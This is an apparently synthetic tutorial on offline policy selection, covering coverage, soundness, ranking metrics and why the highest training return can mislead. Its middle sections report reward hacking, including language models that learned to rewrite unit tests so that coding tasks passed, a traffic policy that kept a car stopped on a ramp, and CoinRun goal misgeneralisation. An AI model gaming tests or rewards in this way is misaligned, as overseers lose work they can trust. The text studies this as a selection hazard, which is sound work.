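# Offline policy selection: choosing which checkpoint to deploy without further interaction

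## The choice to be made and how it is scored

Offline policy selection is the problem of using stored data to choose which of several trained decision-making systems to deploy, before any of them has acted in the setting where it will be used. The problem comes up in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy recorded examples of a task (*demonstrations*), and in the fine-tuning of language models.

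A *policy* is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a robot arm, the observation might be a camera image and the action a motor command. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Training changes the policy gradually, and the training program periodically saves a copy, called a *checkpoint*. The checkpoints the evaluator chooses from are the *candidate set*.

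How much the choice matters varies. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on small sets of mathematics and commonsense questions and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, giving 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. Across 75 runs, the median gap in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points. This gap is modest, and it is harder to identify a better checkpoint beforehand than afterwards. Candidates can also come from several runs. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose among 256 policies per task, which differed in learning algorithm, network size and length of training.

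### Returns, rewards and records

After each action the environment gives back a reward, which is just a number. One complete run of a policy in an environment is a *rollout*, or episode, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. The standard objective, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is the average return

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

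where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards which come late. The $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means an average over the rollouts that policy $\pi$ would produce.

A policy's *training return* is easy to confuse with its *deployment value*. The training return is the total reward per episode that the training program recorded while the policy was still learning. The deployment value is the average total reward the policy would earn in the deployment setting, by the reward its designers intend. Both the setting and the reward may differ between the two. Designers often train on a *proxy reward* because they can measure it. For example, a recommender system may learn from clicks when its designers want people to be glad of what they watched. For language models, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-Guided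 Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* that training reward is easy to use but can favour checkpoints that look strong in training and do poorly afterwards.

*Logged data* are stored records of the observations, actions and rewards that an earlier policy or people produced. Whatever produced them is the *behaviour policy*. In a hospital, the treatment records are the logged data and the doctors' prescribing habits are the behaviour policy. The records show what followed from the treatments that doctors gave. The evaluator can only predict what would have followed from other treatments and, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, cannot test those predictions by trying the treatments.

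This is why *coverage* matters so much: the extent to which the logged data contain the situations a candidate would meet and the actions it would take there. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure it with a ratio,

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the candidate would be in situation $s$ and take action $a$, and $d^{D}(s,a)$ is how often that pair occurs in the data. Suppose a candidate would spend 10% of its steps giving a high dose to feverish patients, and such steps make up 1% of the records. The ratio for that pair is 10. If no doctor ever gave such a patient that dose, the ratio is infinite and the records contain no direct evidence about what would happen. For one family of estimates, Jiang and Xie derive an error bound that grows with $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the number of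 records, so a ratio of 10 calls for ten times the data that a ratio of 1 would need for the same guarantee.

Better coverage does not correct a wrong reward, though. If the logs record clicks as the reward, even a perfect estimate only predicts future clicks, which may differ from what the deployer wants to improve.

### When nobody may try the candidates out

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally learn online, by trying actions that look useful and observing the results, and early in training many of those actions are bad. Levine and colleagues list robotics, education and healthcare as fields where collecting data this way is expensive, and driving and healthcare as fields where it is dangerous. Jiang and Xie add that in clinical trials, recommender systems and online teaching, the patients, users and students are part of the environment and no accurate simulator of them exists, so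 the only environment available is the real one. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) is a clear example, since its policy controls electrical stimulation of a patient's brain.

"Offline" here means that no candidate acts in the deployment setting. The evaluator can use stored data, simulators and, for language models, held-out prompts. A simulator counts as offline only if it is not itself the deployment setting. When researchers test a method on a video game, the game is the deployment setting, so running candidates in it reveals the scores that offline selection is supposed to estimate. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, criticize most papers on offline reinforcement learning for tuning their settings this way. For a robot that will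 work in a real kitchen, a simulated kitchen is another source of imperfect evidence. Simulators and logs can also be combined. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe training candidates in an imperfect simulator and then selecting among them with limited real logged data.

Candidate language models produce output during selection, but no user receives it. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, is a typical example. It saves a checkpoint at every step of its reinforcement-learning run, tests each one on the same set of questions, none of which appeared in training, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Using new questions guards against choosing a checkpoint that has merely memorised its training questions. However, the grader that scores the answers also supplied the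 training reward, so the procedure does not protect against a grader that rewards wrong answers.

A related problem allows a little real interaction. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and Paine, 2021) starts from offline estimates and then uses a small number of live trials, each on the policy most worth testing next. This is outside the definition used here, although many real projects end up running some live trials.

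### The problem stated exactly

Liu and colleagues give the problem a precise form. The evaluator has a finite candidate set $\Pi$ and a dataset $D$ of logged episodes. A selection procedure $\mathcal{L}$ takes both and returns one member of $\Pi$. Write $\pi^{\dagger}$ for the best policy in $\Pi$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sound if

$$\Pr_{D}\Big(J\big(\mathcal{L}(D,\Pi)\big)\ \ge\ J(\pi^{\dagger})-\varepsilon\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

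With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. For example, with $\varepsilon=5$ and $\delta=0.1$, if we could repeat the data collection many times, the procedure would return a policy within 5 points of the best at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee in this definition is weaker than it may seem. It compares the selected checkpoint only with the best *candidate*, so if every candidate is poor, a sound procedure will still return a poor checkpoint. The probability is over datasets, so it describes the procedure and not the chance that a particular selected checkpoint is good. $J$ must also be the deployment value. If the logged rewards are a proxy for that value, the guarantee holds only for the proxy.

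*Off-policy evaluation* (OPE) is the older and closely related problem of estimating one policy's value from data that another policy produced. A sound OPE method must return an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of $J(\pi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Anyone who can do that for every candidate can also select a policy by choosing the one with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, the best policy's estimate is at most $\varepsilon/2$ too low and the chosen policy's is at most $\varepsilon/2$ too high, so the chosen policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

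Selection can be easier than estimating each policy's value, because it needs only the right order at the top. Liu and colleagues give the example of candidates that all have the same value, where a random pick is sound but estimating the common value may still be hard. They also prove that selection is no easier in the worst case. *Lever* (2026), a system for reusing stored policies, uses its offline predictor as a ranking signal and does not claim to estimate performance exactly.

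Even with a ranking, the evaluator may need an absolute estimate of a policy's value to judge the cost and danger of deploying it, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. For example, a hospital may know that one checkpoint is better than another without knowing whether either is better than its doctors. A partial remedy is to include the policy now in use among the candidates, a possibility that Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) mention in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*. If that policy also produced the logs, the evaluator can estimate its value by averaging the logged returns.

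### Three measures and six invented checkpoints

Researchers judge a selection method by comparing its scores with the true values. The run below uses invented numbers to illustrate the usual measures. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the highest.

| Checkpoint | Training return | Offline estimate | Deployment value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (6) | 44 (6) | 38 (6) |
| 2 | 55 (5) | 50 (5) | 52 (4) |
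| 3 | 66 (4) | 65 (1) | 61 (2) |
| 4 | 74 (3) | 60 (2) | 63 (1) |
| 5 | 79 (2) | 58 (3) | 54 (3) |
| 6 | 81 (1) | 57 (4) | 41 (5) |

Training return rises throughout, but deployment value falls after peaking at checkpoint 4. The offline estimates represent what an OPE method might produce from logged data, by reweighting old episodes or by fitting a function that predicts future reward.

*Spearman's rank correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on ranks instead of values. It is 1 when two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties it equals

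$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of checkpoint $i$ and $N$ is the number of checkpoints. Between training return and deployment value the squared differences add up to 26, which gives $\rho = 1-156/210 = 0.26$. Between offline estimate and deployment value they add up to 4, and $\rho = 0.89$.

*Regret@k* is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the best among the $k$ highest-scored candidates. In this run, choosing by training return gives checkpoint 6, which has a value of 41. The best checkpoint has a value of 63, so regret@1 is 22. Choosing by the offline estimate gives checkpoint 3 and a regret@1 of 2, which would satisfy the formal definition's requirement for $\varepsilon=5$ but not for $\varepsilon=1$. Choosing a checkpoint at random, which *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) uses as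 a baseline, would lose 11.5 points on average, less than choosing by training return. Keeping the last checkpoint, the reference that Chang and colleagues use, also gives checkpoint 6 and loses 22 points.

The two checkpoints with the highest offline estimates are 3 and 4, and checkpoint 4 is the true best, so the offline estimate's regret@2 is zero. Using regret@2 assumes that somebody will later find out which of the two is better, normally by running both. This is reasonable when a short live test follows, as in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which ranks candidate policies from historical data and sends the top $k$ to online evaluation. When no test can follow, regret@1 is the appropriate measure.

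*Normalised regret* divides regret by the gap between the best and the worst candidate, which *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) writes as

$$\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\max,\,\text{top-}k}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

In the example, the gap between the best and worst candidates is 63 − 38 = 25, so choosing by training return has a normalised regret of 22/25 = 0.88 and choosing by the offline estimate has one of 2/25 = 0.08. Choosing the best candidate gives 0 and choosing the worst gives 1. Dividing by the gap makes different tasks comparable but hides how many points are at stake. In a run with the 3.5-point spread that Chang and colleagues found typical, the worst choice has a normalised regret of 1 but loses only 3.5 points. The Parkinson's study divides by the best value alone, which would turn 0.88 into 22/63 = 0.35, so figures from two papers cannot be compared without checking their denominators.

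These measures can disagree, sometimes badly. A score that correctly puts checkpoint 4 first but reverses the order of the other five has a rank correlation of −0.14 and zero regret. Inaccurate estimates can also lead to the right choice, and accurate ones to the wrong choice. Estimates that are 30 points too high for every checkpoint are useless for evaluation but still identify the best checkpoint. If the estimates are exact except for 3 extra points on checkpoint 3, the average error is tiny but the wrong checkpoint is selected. In the table, the offline estimate for checkpoint 6 is 16 points too high, by far the largest error, but this does no harm because 57 is still below the highest estimate. If the error had been 25 points, checkpoint 6 would have been selected.

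These measures use only the average return. Yang and colleagues point out that the spread of outcomes may also matter in safety-critical work, and that the same measures can then use a statistic of the bad outcomes instead of the mean.

An evaluator making a real decision cannot fill in the deployment column. Paine and colleagues could because their tasks were simulated, and they ran every policy for 100 episodes. Without those results, the evaluator cannot compute the regret of the choice and has to rely on how carefully the work was done and how well similar methods worked where researchers could check. The evaluator first prepares the candidates and the data, since an estimate cannot make up for records that lack the relevant situations. The next steps are to score each checkpoint offline, compare the scores while accounting for their uncertainty, and decide which checkpoint to deploy,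 if any.

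## Why the highest training return can mislead

Training return is the easiest score to obtain because the training program already records it. In the invented run of six checkpoints, choosing the one with the highest training return lost 22 points. A loss like that can come from a poor measurement of the saved policy, from a reward that differs from the intended one, or from deployment conditions that training rarely covered. More careful measurement fixes only the first of these problems.

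### A fixed checkpoint and a moving average

The return logged with a checkpoint is usually an average over recent training episodes, and the network's weights kept changing during those episodes. Suppose the average covers 100 training steps. If the policy earned 80 for the first 90 steps and 20 for the last ten, the logged return is 74, but the saved checkpoint earns 20. For the same reason, the logged return is too low when a policy is improving quickly.

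The policy in the log was also exploring, taking some actions at random to find out where they lead. Suppose a robot has a 20-step path along a ledge, where any random action makes it fall. If it acts at random on 5% of steps, it gets across only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time, but with exploration switched off it would always get across. A checkpoint that takes a long detour around the ledge could easily have a higher training return and still be worse to deploy.

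Language models explore by drawing each next word at random according to its probability. In deployment, an operator may instead use *greedy* decoding, which always takes the most probable word. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that cheated on 85.0% of coding problems with sampling and 96.3% with greedy decoding. Another of their models cheated on 60.0% with sampling and 60.7% with greedy decoding, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

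Noise can also mislead, especially in selection, because taking the maximum favours lucky measurements. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured return has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the ten will overstate its true value by about 3 points on average. Small evaluations can also get the order wrong. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when the sample size was 500.

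The remedy for these problems is to freeze each checkpoint, turn exploration off and run it again for many episodes in the training environment, provided that this is not also the deployment setting. A policy trained only on logged data has no such environment, and the values its own critic predicts tend to be too high.

### Rewards that put policies in different orders

*Reward hacking* means that optimising a proxy reward leads to poor performance by the intended reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1$ be a policy's average return under one reward function and $J_2$ its average return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

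$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward never rank any two of the robot's eight possible policies in opposite orders.

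But the reversal comes back if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and kitchen, and another always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time. The first has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2, while the second has a return of 1.5 on both.

The reason is that a policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

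where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted count of how often the policy does that. With random choice available, a designer can nudge these counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. Half of the directions raise the proxy return and half lower the true return. Those two halves overlap unless both reward functions increase in exactly the same direction, and any direction in the overlap is a way to gain proxy reward while losing true reward.

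The paper's theorem shows that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy reward is always hackable unless it or the true reward is constant, or the two rank every policy in the same order. In the last case, the proxy is as good as the true reward for choosing between policies. The paper's abstract leaves this case out, so its claim is slightly too strong.

An evaluator, however, chooses from a finite set of checkpoints, and the result for finite sets is more favorable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. So a wrong reward may still order ten checkpoints well enough. If the proxy is unhackable over the candidate set and one checkpoint has the single highest proxy value, no other candidate has a higher deployment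 value. But nobody can check whether the proxy is unhackable without the deployment values.

The definition is also strict, as the paper acknowledges, so a proxy can count as hackable without leading to any hacking in practice. The paper's practical advice is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it.

### When the true reward falls

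In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for reward hacking in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID response, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine plausible but wrong rewards, trained policies on them, and measured the true reward separately. Their main comparison varied the size of the policy network by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment.

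| Environment | Intended aim | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell with size? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
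| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points with smooth movement | Gives movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost to the patient | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

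Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the policy's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. In the traffic case where the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but it also raised average commute time, because the car on the ramp was stuck.

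These falls mostly come from comparing networks of different sizes rather than checkpoints from one run. The closest evidence for checkpoints is a single test in Riverraid, using a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true reward both rose at first, but further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. Varying network size had not exposed this fault, so a proxy that passes one test may fail another.

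The correlation between proxy and true reward is an unreliable sign of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 rollouts per checkpoint and found that it was clearly positive in most cases, even where hacking occurred. The correlations were lower for the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward than for one saved in the first 1% of training, but still high. Episodes that score well on the proxy can usually score well on the true reward too, even while the policy as a whole gets worse.

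They also tried to flag bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector they reported did poorly on at least one task. Guessing would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one 50% of the time. One detector did so 88.9% of the time on a traffic task but only 45.2% of the time on the COVID task.

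Those networks were small and date from 2022. Khalifa and colleagues tracked language models during reinforcement learning. Each problem was an arithmetic puzzle with two files, one for the answer and one containing the tests. A model earned the training reward when the tests passed, whether it had solved the puzzle or rewritten the tests. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and did not use the result in training.

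Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, two learned to cheat by exploiting the tests. The other six improved at the real task despite the imperfect reward. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which contained cheating, before repeating reinforcement learning. These models started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. Most were exploiting the tests within 100 steps, and two reached peak cheating rates between 80% and 90%. Their proxy reward rose while their true reward fell. Llama3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

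For the models that cheated heavily, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward selects one from the wrong end of the run. One response is to use a rule that stops training before over-optimisation begins. Verma describes a similar episode in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, but this is one practitioner's run and mainly an illustration.

Going back to a checkpoint from before the cheating started may not fully solve the problem either. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models first became better at judging whether their own solution was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before sustained cheating began. A checkpoint with no record of cheating may therefore already have some of these abilities.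 *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models earned high visible reward while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives before any training on the task, and that reinforcement learning did not correct this.

### Equal returns, different behaviour

Suppose the reward is right and the measurement exact. Two policies with the same training return can still behave differently once conditions change.

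The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

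This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In new conditions, a policy keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal, so it earns little reward. This low score helps distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward it hacks. In every CoinRun training level, going right also meant getting the coin, so the agent scores badly on its own training reward as soon as the coin moves.

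Another test showed that the agent had learned to move right, rather than to reach the wall where the coin used to be. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going. They also examined the critic, the network that predicts future reward, and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. Using the critic's predictions to choose a checkpoint would therefore not have exposed the problem.

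In a maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not distinguished between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape.

Two other papers have reproduced the CoinRun result. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on the same number of levels and found that it got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent that got the coin only by bumping into it on the way did so in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points may just reflect the standard agent's better ability to stay alive. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the original experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly.

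Why training return misses the difference is easy to see with some arithmetic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risky case as one where a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, close to zero, separates the true goal from the proxy goal, while in deployment the fraction $\beta$ is close to one. Take a coin-seeker that always gets its 10 points, and a right-runner that gets the coin in every ordinary level and in 55% of random ones. With $\alpha=0$ both have a training return of 10. With $\alpha=0.02$ the right-runner earns

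$$0.98\times 10+0.02\times 5.5=9.91.$$

The gap is 0.09 points in training and 4.5 points in deployment if $\beta=1$. Noise could easily hide the training gap.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the question to agents trained on one goal object and then another, because developers now train large models in several stages. Predicting which goal such an agent will pursue in new conditions is still an open research question.

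CoinRun is an example of *underspecification*, where a training procedure could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.1 points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated images averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two seeds could easily differ by several points. Ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which seeds would be more robust, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero.

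The pattern also appeared in tests without artificial damage. Ten retinal-image models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Language models with similarity-task scores between 0.87 and 0.90 differed widely in how closely their judgements followed gender stereotypes about jobs, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. Ordinary accuracy is sometimes informative, however. For a larger image model, it was moderately correlated with accuracy on photographs with unusual settings, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

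D'Amour and colleagues compared classifiers from separate training runs, whereas an evaluator often has checkpoints from a single run, but their argument still applies. If a score barely separates the candidates, the choice between them is close to arbitrary, yet it can matter a good deal later. Training loss in robot imitation has the same weakness.

### A direct test on small language models

Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of choosing a checkpoint when the deployment problems are harder than the training ones. They trained three language models with up to about one billion parameters (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B) on each of three sets of mathematics problems, with three random seeds. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with eight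 questions per step and eight answers per question. They saved ten checkpoints from each run.

Their own method uses the training log but looks only at questions on which the model was unsure. For an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to question $s$, the uncertainty is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a^{t}\mid a^{<t},s),$$

which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it produced. The method averages this over the eight answers, takes the most uncertain $p$% of questions from the 100 steps before a checkpoint, and scores the checkpoint by the mean reward on them. A window holds 800 questions, so with $p=3$ the score rests on 24.

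The alternatives were the mean training reward over the same window, the mean reward on a validation set, the last checkpoint, and the mean over the $p$% of questions with the highest rewards. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the standard deviation over seeds.

| Model | Test | Training reward | Validation reward | Last checkpoint | Highest-reward questions | Most uncertain questions |
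|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH-500 | 19.7 ± 0.1 | 21.5 ± 0.4 | 21.0 ± 0.9 | 20.7 ± 1.0 | 20.3 ± 0.4 |
| | Minerva | 1.7 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 0.0 |
| | Olympiad | 3.3 ± 0.5 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 1.6 |
| | AMC 2023 | 2.5 ± 2.0 | 3.3 ± 3.8 | 6.7 ± 2.9 | 5.8 ± 4.7 | 7.5 ± 6.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MATH-500 | 75.4 ± 0.0 | 75.4 ± 0.0 | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 75.4 ± 0.0 | 75.4 ± 0.0 |
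| | Minerva | 13.7 ± 0.5 | 12.9 ± 1.0 | 13.6 ± 2.2 | 13.4 ± 0.3 | 14.7 ± 0.9 |
| | Olympiad | 23.8 ± 1.7 | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 25.6 ± 1.6 | 24.9 ± 0.6 | 25.1 ± 2.7 |
| | AMC 2023 | 47.5 ± 2.0 | 52.5 ± 13.9 | 47.5 ± 4.3 | 49.2 ± 6.2 | 50.8 ± 1.2 |
| Falcon3-1B | MATH-500 | 18.5 ± 0.9 | 18.2 ± 1.4 | 17.5 ± 0.9 | 18.4 ± 0.9 | 20.2 ± 0.6 |
| | Minerva | 2.9 ± 1.1 | 3.6 ± 0.4 | 4.8 ± 0.9 | 2.9 ± 0.5 | 3.8 ± 0.2 |
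| | Olympiad | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 2.2 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 1.0 | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 1.1 |
| | AMC 2023 | 5.0 ± 4.1 | 3.3 ± 1.4 | 4.1 ± 1.4 | 6.7 ± 1.2 | 5.8 ± 1.2 |

The abstract claims that the method "consistently identifies checkpoints with stronger generalization". According to the paper's count, it ranked first or tied for first in 6 of the 12 rows above, in 9 of 12 after training on the competition problems of DeepScaleR, and in 5 of 12 after training on GSM-symbolic, a set of variations on GSM8K. The total, 20 out of 36, is higher than any rival's but hardly consistent. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on GSM-symbolic, the checkpoints it picked scored 24.4% on the Olympiad problems, the lowest of the five methods, compared with 26.7% for those picked by training reward.

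Averaging the published means over all nine combinations of model and training set gives a clearer view.

| Test | Training reward | Validation reward | Last checkpoint | Highest-reward questions | Most uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| Minerva | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Olympiad | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
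| All four | 18.4 | 18.5 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The method has the highest average over the four tests in all nine combinations, but most of its advantage comes from AMC 2023, by far the smallest test. The paper gives the test's size as 50 problems, though the scores change in steps that fit 40, so a lead of 5 points is about two problems per run. The next largest gain over the last checkpoint is on MATH-500, but Nguyen and colleagues chose $p$ for each model and training set by accuracy on that same test. On Minerva and the Olympiad problems, the uncertainty score and the last checkpoint perform almost equally well.

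Tuning on a test set also weakens the claim that the method needs no validation data. When no tuning is possible, the paper recommends $p=3$ for weak models and $p=10$ for stronger ones, and reports that these values perform almost as well as tuned ones. A separate group would need to confirm this result with more seeds and larger models. The result tables leave out the best of the ten checkpoints, so readers cannot calculate any method's regret.

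In the study, selecting checkpoints by training reward did no better on average than keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no scores. Selecting by validation reward did no better either, probably because the validation questions came from the same sources as the training questions and the tests were harder.

### What a low training return can rule out

Training return is still useful for finding checkpoints that have plainly failed. A policy that cannot finish the training levels, or a language model whose reward has dropped to near zero after a bad update, is unlikely to do better in deployment. In the invented run, the two checkpoints with the lowest training returns had deployment values of 38 and 52, so discarding them would have kept the best candidate, at 63.

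The cut-off for discarding low-scoring checkpoints should be set relative to a known reference, such as the model's score before training, rather than the highest score in the run. Suppose early checkpoints pass 40% of tests legitimately and later ones pass 95% by rewriting the tests. A rule that drops every checkpoint below half the maximum score would discard all the legitimate ones and keep those that rewrite tests. A sudden jump in training return is therefore a reason to read some of the policy's outputs before keeping the checkpoint.

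## Preparing the candidate checkpoints and the data

An evaluator can choose only from checkpoints saved during training and can judge them fairly only on data held out from it, so some of the preparation has to happen before training starts.

### How often to save and how many to score

Keeping only the final checkpoint is risky. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) reports that, in one case with 20 demonstrations, the average return fell from 802 at the best checkpoint to 218 at the last. The 802 slightly overstates that checkpoint's performance because the researchers picked it for its high score, but luck probably explains only a small part of the drop.

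Saving a checkpoint takes only disk space, but scoring one takes computation and makes it more likely that the winner was just lucky, so it makes sense to score only some of the checkpoints saved. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft did this for a model that suggests code edits. The team scored a checkpoint every 100 training steps on 19 test cases. In later stages of training, it also scored more checkpoints near promising ones, for instance every tenth step from 350 to 450 if step 400 had done well. The checkpoints that passed went on to four larger offline benchmarks, then to human testers and finally to live experiments.

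Nineteen cases can catch a checkpoint that repeats an old mistake, but they are too few to rank good checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint would pass 80% of all cases of this kind. Its chance of passing all 19 is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%. If ten such checkpoints had independent results, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 14%, and with 100 it would be 77%. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to pass and fail the same cases, so the real increase would be smaller, but a finer grid of checkpoints still makes a perfect score by luck more likely.

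How closely spaced the scored checkpoints should be depends on how noisy the scores are. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores for the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model spanned 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a question-answering benchmark. They measure noise as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores divided by the mean score. Across benchmarks, this measure closely tracked the noise from changing the random seed or the order of the training data, so one run is enough to estimate that noise. If neighbouring checkpoints routinely differ by a point, a one-point lead is a poor reason to score the checkpoints between them.

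Heineman and colleagues also averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints. When they used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model, averaging raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-task average. An evaluator could use the same method to find a good stretch of a run, but not to identify the best checkpoint within it.

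### Why neighbouring checkpoints can behave differently

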